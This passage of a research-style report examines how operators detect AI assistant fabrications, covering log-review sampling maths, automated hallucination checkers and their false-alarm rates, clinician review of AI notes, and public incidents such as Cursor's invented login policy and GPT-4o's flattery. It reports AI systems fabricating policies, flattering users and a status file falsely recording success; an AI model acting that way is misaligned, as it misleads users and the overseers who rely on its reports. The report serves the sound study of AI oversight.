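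HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, comes closer to making operators read their records. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to "regularly review records of information system activity", such as audit logs, but doesn't define "regularly". The Memorial case suggests that a year without review is too long, but doesn't settle how much sooner a review must happen. The rule is also about protecting patient data, so a hospital could review every access to its records on time without ever checking whether an AI-written note matches the consultation.

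None of these laws sets a deadline for reading a log to check whether an AI's answer was true. California's rule on police reports has the longest retention period but does not require any review.

### How long an error lasts under sampling

Suppose an airline's assistant takes 10,000 calls a day and fabricates something in 10 of them. Reviewers read a random 1% of calls, twice the rate in the earlier example, and recognise half of the fabrications they read. All of these numbers are assumptions.

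Each fabrication has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% chance of detection. On average, the reviewers will therefore make their first detection at the 200th fabrication (1 ÷ 0.005). At 10 fabrications a day, that takes 20 days. In general:

average days to first detection = 1 ÷ (fabrications per day × share sampled × share recognised)

The number of misinformed callers depends only on the last two terms. If the assistant fabricated something once a day instead of 10 times, the first detection would take 200 days, but the assistant would still have misinformed about 200 callers by then.

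The wait can also be much longer than the average. Reviewers have a 22% chance of finding nothing in the first 30 days and a 5% chance of finding nothing in the first 60. An airline that reviews 3,000 calls in a month without finding a fabrication might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its assistant doesn't make things up.

Raising the sampling rate would take a lot of reviewers' time. They read about 2,000 calls for every fabrication they recognise, which at 10 minutes a call is more than 300 hours of work.

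So far the reviewers have read each day's sample on the same day. Many organisations would let the calls pile up and review them in batches, which lengthens the wait:

| When reviewers read the sample | Average time to first detection | Callers misinformed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 20 days | About 200 |
| Every 7 days | 24 days | About 240 |
| Every 30 days | 39 days | About 390 |
| Every 90 days | 91 days | About 910 |

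With monthly batches, a call waits 15 days on average before anyone reads it. A customer with 30 days to claim a refund might still be in time if the airline phones them straight away. With quarterly batches, the average wait is 45 days, and most of these customers will already have missed the deadline.

#### Repeated errors and one-off errors

How much the first detection helps depends on whether the fabrications are similar. Suppose all 10 each day are the same invented goodwill extension. Once a reviewer recognises it, the airline can correct the assistant and search its logs for the phrase. It can then contact the about 200 other callers who were told of the extension and decide whether to honour it. If the correction takes two days, another 20 people will hear about the extension.

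The 20-day average assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of recognising the error each time they see it. If there is instead an even chance that they always recognise it or never do, they will either catch it after 10 days on average or not at all.

A repeated error that occurs less often may go unnoticed until the earliest records of it are gone. Suppose the assistant mentions the extension once a day, and the airline deletes its logs after six months, the minimum period in the AI Act. Even if each reading gives reviewers an independent chance to catch the error, there is about a 40% chance that they won't have found it by the time the records of the first calls are deleted. The airline could still correct the assistant, but it would no longer know which callers had been misinformed at the start.

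If the 10 daily fabrications are all different, each detection helps only one caller. The reviewers find one about every 20 days, so they catch about 18 of the 3,650 fabrications in a year.

The airline can detect fabrications sooner, without hiring anyone, by choosing which calls to read. Suppose that one call in 10 concerns a deadline or an exception to the rules, and that these calls contain eight of the 10 daily fabrications. Reviewers who read only these calls can cover 10% of them, and the first detection takes two and a half days instead of 20. This requires a log that staff can filter by subject, and nobody would look for the other two daily fabrications in the remaining calls.

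Targeting helps much less with one-off errors. The reviewers would catch about 146 a year instead of 18, and more than 3,500 callers would still act on something the assistant made up. Reaching most of those callers would require checking nearly every call within days, and at this volume only an automated checker could realistically do that.

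## Can reviewers recognise a fabrication from the records

An automated checker can review all 10,000 of the airline's daily calls within hours. But it will flag many more correct answers than fabrications, so people still have to judge the flagged answers. The little evidence on how well they do this suggests that professionals miss most of the errors in fluent AI drafts.

### How an automated checker works

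Suppose the assistant tells a caller, "We cancelled your flight, so you can have a refund. You have ninety days to claim, and you can do it on our website." The usual method has four steps:

1. The checker splits the reply into claims that can be true or false on their own. Here there are four: the airline cancelled the flight, the caller can have a refund, the deadline is 90 days, and the website accepts claims.
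2. For each claim, it searches the log for passages that bear on it, such as the booking record or the refund conditions.
3. It judges whether those passages support the claim. The booking record supports the first one. A page that reads "within 30 days" does not support the third.
4. It flags the call and shows the unsupported claim next to the closest passage.

A language model normally does most of this. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, describes a checker that scores an answer by the share of its claims that are supported, so this reply would get 75%. That average is a poor way to flag errors, because an answer with nine correct claims and one invented deadline scores 90%, even though the invented deadline costs the customer money.

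The airline could instead flag every call in which the checker finds at least one unsupported claim, but then the chance of wrongly flagging a call rises with the number of claims in it. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 10% of error-free calls with ten claims each (1 − 0.99^10).

A checker can also invent its evidence. To guard against this, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, accept supporting text only if it appears word for word in the material the system had read. They compared their checker with human annotators on 50 sentences, using six possible labels. The checker and the annotators chose the same label for 76% of them.

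### How many fabrications checkers catch

The most recent figures come from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). One of its tests used 2,675 answers that language models had written from supplied source material. Human annotators had marked 943 of these answers as containing something that the source contradicted or did not support.

Three checkers tied at about 82.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed answers flagged and the share of sound answers passed. But they made very different mistakes. A small model called pplx, which returns only a verdict and a probability, missed 31.5% of the flawed answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. The third, jev, was in between. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests checkers on chains of reasoning,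 found a similar trade-off. The model with the highest detection rate (94.7%) also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains.

Checkers have done better on clinical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave checkers the transcript of a consultation and a note that was either clean or contained one planted error. A GPT-family model flagged 84.0% of the notes with added or altered content and 8.9% of the clean ones. With the same instructions, a Gemini model flagged 92.6% and 2.7%, respectively. Planted errors may be easier to spot than errors models make on their own, which could explain part of the improvement over Liu's results.

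### What 206 flags a day would mean

Suppose, as before, that 10 of the airline's 10,000 daily calls contain a fabrication. Its checker catches six of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990 calls. That makes about 206 flags a day, of which 3% are real. The published error rates would give the airline these results:

| Checker | Fabrications caught | Other calls wrongly flagged | Flags per day | Share of flags that are real |
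|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline example | 60% | 2% | 206 | 2.9% |
| pplx | 68.5% | 3.2% | 327 | 2.1% |
| jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 1,447 | 0.5% |
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 2,887 | 0.3% |
| GPT-family model (clinical notes) | 84.0% | 8.9% | 898 | 0.9% |
| Gemini model (clinical notes) | 92.6% | 2.7% | 279 | 3.3% |

The false-alarm rate in the last row, which looks best, is based on three wrong flags among 112 clean notes. The true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 8%, or roughly 100 to 800 false alarms a day.

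Most flags are false because fabrications are rare. In Liu's test, 35% of the answers were flawed, and about 92% of pplx's flags were correct. If pplx had the same error rates on the airline's calls, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 92% figure to a customer who would find that nearly all the flags were false.

At 10 minutes a call, reviewing 206 flagged calls takes 34 hours, which is a day's work for four or five people and more than a small team could handle. However, a flagged call is about 29 times as likely as a random one to contain a fabrication (2.9% against 0.1%). If reviewers recognise half of the fabrications they read, they need to read about 69 flagged calls to recognise one, compared with 2,000 random calls. A team that read every flagged call would recognise three fabrications a day, or about 1,100 a year. A team that read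 a random 1% of calls would do half as much work and recognise 18 a year.

A second checker could reduce the number of flags. If gpt-6-sol checked only the calls that pplx had flagged, and their mistakes were independent, the airline would get about 98 flags a day, including six real fabrications. Their mistakes probably overlap, so the real gain would be smaller. At the prices Liu and colleagues paid, checking 10,000 answers would cost about 34 cents with pplx and $41 with gpt-6-sol, far less than the reviewers' time.

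### Errors that get past a checker

Answers copied from a wrong source, such as the outdated refund page, will get past a checker. Vykopal and colleagues therefore also record whether the source supporting each claim is credible. They found disinformation sites among the sources in 15% of GPT-5's conversations and 3.5% of Perplexity's. The airline's problem is simpler. It could keep a list of current pages and flag any answer that draws on another page, although this works only if somebody keeps the list up to date.

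If the relevant passage is missing from the log, a strict checker will flag every answer that relied on it, true or false, while a lenient one will judge by whether the answer sounds plausible. Fox and colleagues ran one of their checkers on 300 medical texts that came without any source. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51.3% of those with an error. It could do that well because language models contain a lot of information about medicine. They contain much less about one airline's internal rules, such as whether it has a "goodwill extension".

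Checkers are also bad at noticing what an answer leaves out. The GPT-family checker that caught 84.0% of added or altered content flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission, hardly more than its 8.9% for clean notes. Suppose the refund page gives 30 days for most fares and 14 for sale fares, and the assistant mentions only the 30. The log supports that answer, but a caller with a sale fare could miss the deadline.

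Fox and colleagues got better results by having the checker first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. But their more sensitive version found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

#### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work on a task, one may summarise a document for the next, which treats the summary as its source. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open-source research systems in which some agents search the web, others take notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from a single document contained errors. When an agent summarised all the documents from a search, the error rate was 62.0%.

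In one example, a search agent made up a claim and the next two agents repeated it faithfully. A checker that compared the final report only with the orchestrator's notes would have passed the claim. To find such an error, the checker has to trace each claim back through the agents to an original document. With a voice system like GPT-Live, the spoken sentence adds another step to trace.

Most of the errors in AI-Q's reports were citation problems rather than fabrications. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors, and only about 30% of those were claims that its notes didn't fully support. In the rest, it had dropped a citation, left the list of citations incomplete, or used a note that never had a citation. A checker that treats every bad citation as a fabrication would therefore send reviewers many claims that the log does support.

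Giving the orchestrator the original snippets instead of another agent's notes raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four points, so some of that gain may be chance.

#### The evidence a model names

A checker that relies on the assistant's own citations may also look at the wrong passage. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested in *OmniTrace* whether models cite the evidence they use. They measured how much less likely the model's original answer became when they hid the parts of the input that the model had cited, and when they hid the parts picked out by OmniTrace, their method of reading the model's internal attention.

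Hiding the parts of a recording that OmniTrace chose affected the Qwen2.5-Omni model 3.1 times as much as hiding the same number of parts that the model cited. The ratio was 1.7 for documents, and there was no difference for video. The model gave a valid citation in 82% of its answers about documents but only 38% of those about recordings. Of the 120 answers about recordings that included a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

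The pattern doesn't hold for another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, which cited passages and seconds of video that mattered more than the ones OmniTrace chose. All three models in the study are fairly small, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

The airline's checker should therefore search every passage in the log, not only those the assistant cited. That would show whether a claim has support, but not which page produced a wrong answer, and the airline needs to know that to take the page down. OmniTrace could help find the page, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an airline that rents its model from another company doesn't have.

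#### Shared blind spots

If "ninety days" seems plausible to the assistant, it may also seem plausible to a checker built on a similar model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that a model judging an answer is prone to the same bias towards plausible text as the model that wrote it. The problem is probably worst when the log is incomplete, because a checker that has the refund page can compare the answer with it instead of relying on plausibility.

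The instructions given to a checking model can matter much more than whether a model from a different company is used. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models review 1,295 suspected errors in AI-written clinical notes. One model confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions to reject a suspected error whenever that was defensible, and 79.0% under lenient instructions. Adding a second model from another company, with a third to settle disagreements, changed the strict result by only about one percentage point. An airline could therefore cut its reported fabrication rate considerably just by rewording the checker's instructions.

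### What professionals catch in AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested primary care doctors on AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of these errors. They caught omissions about as often as objective errors, whereas automated checkers are much worse at catching omissions.

If the airline's reviewers recognised a third of fabrications instead of half, reading all 206 flags would catch two a day instead of three. But the comparison is rough, because a doctor approving a reply has to check the whole message for errors, while the airline's checker points its reviewers to a particular claim.

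Doctors also review the clinical notes that AI scribes draft from listening to consultations. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 current users reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff surveyed during a trial reported fabrications, including medications and allergies that nobody had discussed. These surveys can't show how many errors people missed, because they count only the ones people noticed.

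The errors that people notice may be the strangest ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language note in which the drug pantoprazole had become "plantenzorg", or plant care, which even a tired doctor would probably catch. Fox and colleagues found less conspicuous errors when they ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps. Another recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that remained after the strict review.

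They did not measure how many of these errors a clinician would catch before signing. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, write that no study has measured this for trainee doctors either. The closest figures come from Bergman and colleagues (2026), researchers at a scribe vendor, whose results Fox and colleagues report. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the vendor's AI notes, and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The researchers deliberately made one method more sensitive than the other, so errors the clinicians missed may not account for the whole difference.

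### Does having the source help?

Reviewers almost certainly need the records to catch errors that sound right. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary in which a patient's diabetes medication had gone up "due to worsening control". That is an ordinary reason, and nobody could have discovered from the summary alone that it was wrong. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet.

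A small check on the clinical-note research points to the same conclusion. A physician on the research team reviewed ten suspected omissions, eight of them with only an extract of the note, and declined to judge two because the extracts were too short. In another exercise, the same physician was asked whether one particular fact appeared in each of ten notes and gave a definite answer every time. With one reviewer and so few notes, this only weakly suggests that people do better with the whole document and a narrow question.

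If the log is complete, the airline's reviewers would see the claim "90 days" next to a passage that reads "30 days", and might well recognise more than half of the fabrications. They would need longer to rule out an invented policy.

### What might raise detection

**Highlighted mismatches** save reviewers from searching the whole call, but they may also make reviewers too ready to agree. Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge samples of suspected errors. One accepted 29 of 30 as genuine, and the other accepted all 16, including all 13 that the strict review had rejected. Nearly all of them may have been genuine by a doctor's standards, or, as the researchers acknowledge, clinicians asked to check flags may tend to accept them. An airline reviewer with that habit would report 200 non-existent fabrications a day, and the airline might phone customers to change answers that were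 right.

Reviewers may also start to dismiss flags without reading them properly, because they will see about 33 false alarms for every real fabrication.

If the airline ranked its flags by the checker's confidence and had people read only the top 50, reviewers would have more time for each. However, Liu and colleagues found that confidence scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well, so reviewers would miss some real fabrications ranked below the top 50.

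A checklist might also help. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians used a form with four error types to evaluate 356 AI-drafted notes and reported omissions in 18% of them, close to the 15.4% that the strict automated review found in other products. This suggests that doctors can find omissions when a form lists them as an error type, but the study included no planted errors, so it could not measure how many they missed.

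Raka and colleagues propose using **planted errors** for training. Students correct notes with errors of increasing difficulty, then compare how well they think they did with how many errors they caught. The airline could slip similar errors into its daily review. Adding 20 to the 206 flags would raise the share that contain an error from 3% to about 12%, giving reviewers more reason to stay alert. After 100 planted errors, the airline would know its reviewers' recognition rate to within about 10 percentage points, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones.

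Reviewers would also know that somebody was looking at their results. Axios reports that a March 2026 paper found service workers skipped checking AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### Testing the airline's reviewers

An operator could test which of these measures work by randomly assigning its reviewers to three groups. The first would get only the transcript of each flagged call, the second would also get the logged passages, and the third would get both with the mismatch highlighted. The operator would plant invented deadlines, invented policies and answers from outdated pages, then count the errors reviewers recognised and the correct answers they rejected.

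Each group would need to see about 130 planted errors for the experiment to reliably detect a rise in recognition from a third to a half. The number would be somewhat higher because each reviewer would judge several errors. If only 3% of the calls contained errors, as among the airline's flags, each group would have to read about 4,300 calls, which would take about 720 hours. Putting errors in half of the calls would require far less reading, but it would not show whether reviewers stay alert when nearly every flag is false. The airline's team already reads 206 flags a day, so it could finish the calls for all three groups in about nine weeks.

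If reviewers with highlighted passages recognised most errors at the 3% rate and rejected few correct answers, the airline could reasonably rely on them to protect individual callers from the fabrications its checker flags. If they did no better than the doctors in Biro's study, the flags would still help the airline find errors that the assistant repeats, but most callers who heard a one-off fabrication would never get a correction.

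## Who found the errors that became public

In the failures that became public, customers or outsiders were usually the first to notice the assistant's fabrication. Public cases alone can't show who catches most errors, though, because a company that catches one through testing or log review and quietly fixes it leaves little for anyone to report.

The table covers 11 failures in which people got answers without the sources behind them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents four of them, all from a personal assistant that sends digests and answers over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu runs the assistant and appears to be its only user. The last three cases weren't mainly about fabrication, but OpenAI and Anthropic explained how the problems got past their tests.

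| Case | What users got | Who noticed first | Time from release | Could the operator's records have shown it? | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple news summaries, December 2024 | A false headline under the BBC's name | The BBC or its readers | Within a week of the worldwide rollout | Probably not, because phones wrote the summaries | Suspended news summaries a month later |
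| Cursor support bot, April 2025 | An email about a rule that didn't exist | Customers publicised it; the company recognised it | Unclear; the company replied three hours after a Reddit post | Yes, next to its real policies | Denied the rule and apologised |
| Washington Post podcasts, December 2025 | Spoken news with invented quotes | The paper's own testers | Before release | Yes, next to the articles | Released the podcasts as a beta |
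| Amazon video recaps, December 2025 | A narrated recap with a wrong date and plot | Viewers | Six weeks at most | Yes, next to the episodes | Removed the recaps |
| Wu's assistant, 2026: industry news | An analysis of an invented crisis | Probably Wu, reading the output | Hours to days after the error | Yes: the stored input held error messages, not news | Kept error messages out of the input |
| Wu's assistant, 2026: chat | Unrequested instructions to change a security setting | Probably Wu | Hours to days after the error | Yes: an old system alert was in the chat history | Removed alerts from the chat before the model reads it |
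| Wu's assistant, 2026: weekly review | Leftover headings that passed for a review | Probably Wu | Weeks after the error | Partly: a status file wrongly recorded success | Published a postmortem |
| Wu's assistant, 2026: evening digest | News of a software release that never happened | Probably Wu | Hours to days after the error | Yes: the input was a list of research papers | Told its models never to use the invented phrase |
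| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and excessive agreement | Users, though some testers had felt uneasy | Three days | Partly: OpenAI had no test for flattery | Withdrew the update |
| Anthropic's Claude, August–September 2025 | Worse answers, some with odd characters | Users | About four weeks until Anthropic opened an incident | Yes, but privacy rules limited who could read them | Fixed three bugs and explained them |
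| Anthropic's Claude Code, March–April 2026 | A forgetful, repetitive coding assistant | Users | Within days of the first change | Probably: faulty requests lacked earlier reasoning | Reversed or fixed three changes |

Users or outsiders first identified the problem in five of the seven company products. The Washington Post identified its own problem first, and at Cursor each side did part of the work.

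### Four products that misled their users

Cursor's customers exposed a fabricated policy without realising that it was fabricated. In April 2025, Cursor, an AI code editor, started logging some people out when they switched devices. A customer asked support why, and a bot called "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Fortune. eWeek quotes the email as calling the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

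The customer posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News. Others took the email as proof of a real change, and several said they were cancelling. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative replied on Reddit three hours later that the bot was wrong. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised and, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, blamed the episode on a hallucination and a bug in how the editor managed sessions.

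Cursor's customers, like a caller who hears of a "goodwill extension", had no good way to tell that the rule was invented. They reported it, and the company recognised the error once somebody there read the report. This worked because the rule made people angry enough to complain in public. If a bot instead invents a short refund deadline, the company may receive fewer claims and no complaints.

The Washington Post found errors in "Your Personal Podcast", in which AI voices present news chosen for each listener, before releasing it in December 2025. Testers graded the scripts as publishable or not in three rounds, and between 68% and 84% failed, according to *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025). The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so the share with serious errors was probably lower. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the model's instructions were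 unlikely to help much. The product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a label warning that they could contain errors.

*Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reported that staff had flagged misattributed and invented quotes within 48 hours of the release. *The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’* (Darcy, 2025) describes them raising alarms in the newsroom's internal channel for editorial standards. A spokesperson answered that the product was in beta and that the newspaper fully launches such products only if they succeed with customers. The app advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material, according to OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025).

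The public learned about the tests because somebody gave the results to a reporter. Better checking would have changed little, since the company already knew that most scripts did not meet its standards.

Apple's best-known AI error came to light through the BBC, an outsider whose name was on it. In December 2024 an iPhone condensed three BBC headlines into one notification, which began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione on suspicion of murdering an insurance executive, and he was alive in prison. Users could tap the summary to read the original headlines, according to 9to5Mac, but the summary gave them no reason to. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment (Silicon UK, *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*). Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to disable the feature, which had reached users worldwide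 only the week before (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*, 2024).

Later false alerts announced that Luke Littler had won a darts final he had not yet played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* quotes Apple's statement that summaries for news and entertainment apps would be "temporarily unavailable". The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple put summaries for other apps in italics and added a warning that they might contain mistakes.

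The software developer Willison (2024) thought a small model on each phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple probably had no central log of them and could check an individual summary no better than Nabla could after erasing its recordings of medical consultations. The BBC could detect the error because it knew what it had published and because a reader can show somebody a notification. A travel agent would have neither advantage if a voice assistant said something false and damaging about them in a phone call.

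Viewers who knew *Fallout* found errors in Amazon's AI-narrated recap that any reviewer at the company had missed. Amazon began testing such recaps on Prime Video, its streaming service, in November 2025. Slashdot's *Amazon Prime Video Pulls AI-Powered Recaps After Fallout Flub* (2025) reports that the recap of the first season placed a flashback in "1950s America" instead of 2077. It also got a scene between two main characters wrong, according to Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025). Viewers pointed out the errors on Twitter and Reddit, and Amazon quietly removed the recaps, as Thurrott notes, days before the second season began on 17 December. It removed them for all five series in the test.

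Everyone who watched that recap apparently saw the same video, so a few knowledgeable viewers were enough to expose the error. Amazon could also have caught it by having one employee who knew the series watch the recap once. An airline can't check 10,000 different calls a day that way.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests missed

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It changed the model's instructions that night and started withdrawing the update on Monday. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user reports before the withdrawal.

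OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had scored well on prepared test questions and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

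Users may also have helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the ratings weakened the training signal that had been limiting flattery. Ratings could mislead an airline in the same way. A caller who hears "ninety days" will probably be happier with the answer than one who hears "thirty", until the airline refuses the claim.

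Before this episode, OpenAI tested for hallucination but used the results more to track progress than to block a release. Afterward, it promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release.

At Anthropic, the first of three overlapping bugs began degrading some of Claude's answers on 5 August 2025. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic fixed that bug on 4 September. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the causes. Anthropic admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

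In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said that privacy controls limited how and when engineers could read conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. A user who submits a bad answer therefore gives the company a warning and a conversation that its engineers can examine. An airline with similar privacy rules could get some of the same benefit by asking callers who complain for permission to review the call.

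Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but six months later users again noticed errors before the company did. On 4 March 2026 it reduced how long Claude Code, its coding agent, reasons by default. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent discard its earlier reasoning. On 16 April it instructed the agent to write less, which made its code worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses to their complaints.

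Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product initially reproduced the faults. The 26 March bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated changes also hid it, one of them an experiment that only employees were running. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

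Anthropic found one of the three causes itself, an instruction telling the agent to write less. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. It withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

These users noticed because many answers got worse on work they knew well. Anthropic still found their early reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. A caller who gets one false deadline from an otherwise reliable assistant would see no such decline.

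### Why errors caught internally stay out of sight

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between an error and a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and report it, and the database must then pick up the report. Cases that pass all four filters tend to be dramatic, easy to blame on AI, and harmful to English-speaking people with the means to complain. Apple's false headline fits that description much better than a wrong refund deadline.

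The AI Incident Database, a widely used public collection, relies on press coverage, and its contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the press reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) therefore warns against treating the database as representative of what goes wrong. Errors that operators catch and fix privately are rarely reported.

If errors caught by users are more likely to become public, users can appear to catch most errors even when companies catch more. Suppose companies catch 900 of 1,000 errors and users catch the other 100. If 1% of the companies' catches and half of the users' become public, the public list will contain nine errors caught by companies and 50 caught by users. Users will have caught about 85% of the errors on the list but only 10% of all errors.

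Leaving Cursor aside, users and outsiders found the errors in five of the other six company products in the table, and insiders found them in one. Even if both groups caught the same number of errors, we would see this ratio if those caught by users and outsiders were five times as likely to become public. The true difference in likelihood could easily be larger. The Post's test results would be missing from the table if nobody had leaked them.

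Company filings don't supply the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what companies had disclosed to the US securities regulator. It counted a match if a filing mentioned the relevant type of risk, even if the filing didn't adequately describe the incident or say who found it. The study could not include private companies such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that operators can collect much fuller data about their own failures. Outsiders can't analyse that data if it stays inside the company.

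### Registers that do not depend on publicity

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's internal incident register, which includes failures that never made the news. Automated monitors detected 61.7% of the incidents and people reported the rest. Those people included Microsoft's engineers as well as customers, so the company itself caught at least 61.7%.

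Monitoring worked less well for AI services than for Microsoft's other cloud services, where people reported only 13.7% of incidents. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to how new the AI services were, with nearly half still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of software. When a model returned a bad answer without a technical error, users often had to report it. Bad answers and faulty content filters together made up 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely.

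*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study by Microsoft engineers, reports a higher detection rate in a more recent sample. It covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a system that runs AI models for customers. Automatic alerts caught 115 of them (74%) before a customer reported anything. However, all 156 came with an error code, such as one for a timeout or server failure, whereas an assistant that invents a refund deadline returns its answer with a code that signals success.

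*FailureAtlas* (2026) calls failures with visible signals "loud" and those that pass every standard health check "silent". Engineers fix loud failures sooner because their monitors detect them. A developer found one silent bug only by reading the raw output while investigating an apparently unrelated error. Microsoft's 74% describes how well it notices that a service has broken, and is little guide to how often it would notice a false answer. Registers also leave out any fabrication that nobody has noticed.

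The counts that operators publish voluntarily have a different bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. An airline that reports 500 fabrications may have a better assistant than one that reports five, if the first airline looked much harder.

#### One assistant's complete log

Wu's log contains the kind of error that Microsoft's figures mostly leave out. It covers all 22 silent failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that ended in a full postmortem. In one, a badly encoded character made some requests fail, and a script stored the resulting error messages where news for the model should have been. The model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models), and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest.

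A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, which had gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks reported no problem through most of the incidents. Wu acknowledges that the result is partly circular, because failures that the tests caught would never have entered the log. The log also covers only one system, and the people who classified the failures had built it, with help from an AI model. The 70% figure therefore can't be applied to companies in general, but the incidents show that a large set of tests can miss errors that a reader notices.

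Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them in advance, but the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up, tried to replace the human reader with an automated observer built around a language model. The observer detected all six known failures that the researchers reintroduced and raised no false alarms on four clean cases. It detected none of the four failures they had held back to test it on something new. When they let it act on live output for 12 days, it flagged nothing, so its accuracy in real use remained unknown.

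Wu was both the assistant's operator and its user, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two found these errors. It helped that somebody who knew what the output should contain read it regularly. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week for this. An airline could give the same job to experienced staff, although they would hear only a tiny share of the calls.

#### Estimating the errors that nobody found

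An operator could estimate how many errors everyone misses by comparing the errors that two groups find separately. Suppose that in one month the airline's reviewers find 40 fabrications and customers report 30, with six on both lists. The reviewers found six of the customers' 30, or 20%. If they caught the same share of all fabrications, their 40 would be 20% of a total of about 200. Customers would have caught about 15% of that total, and both groups would have missed about 136.

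The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an error more likely to be on the other. In practice, everyone is much more likely to notice a strange error than a plausible one, so the real total would probably exceed 200. The airline would also have to keep its reviewers from seeing the complaints before they choose which calls to read. Even a rough estimate would reveal more about who catches errors than any list of public failures, because it would allow for errors that nobody caught.

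## What makes operators look for errors and disclose them

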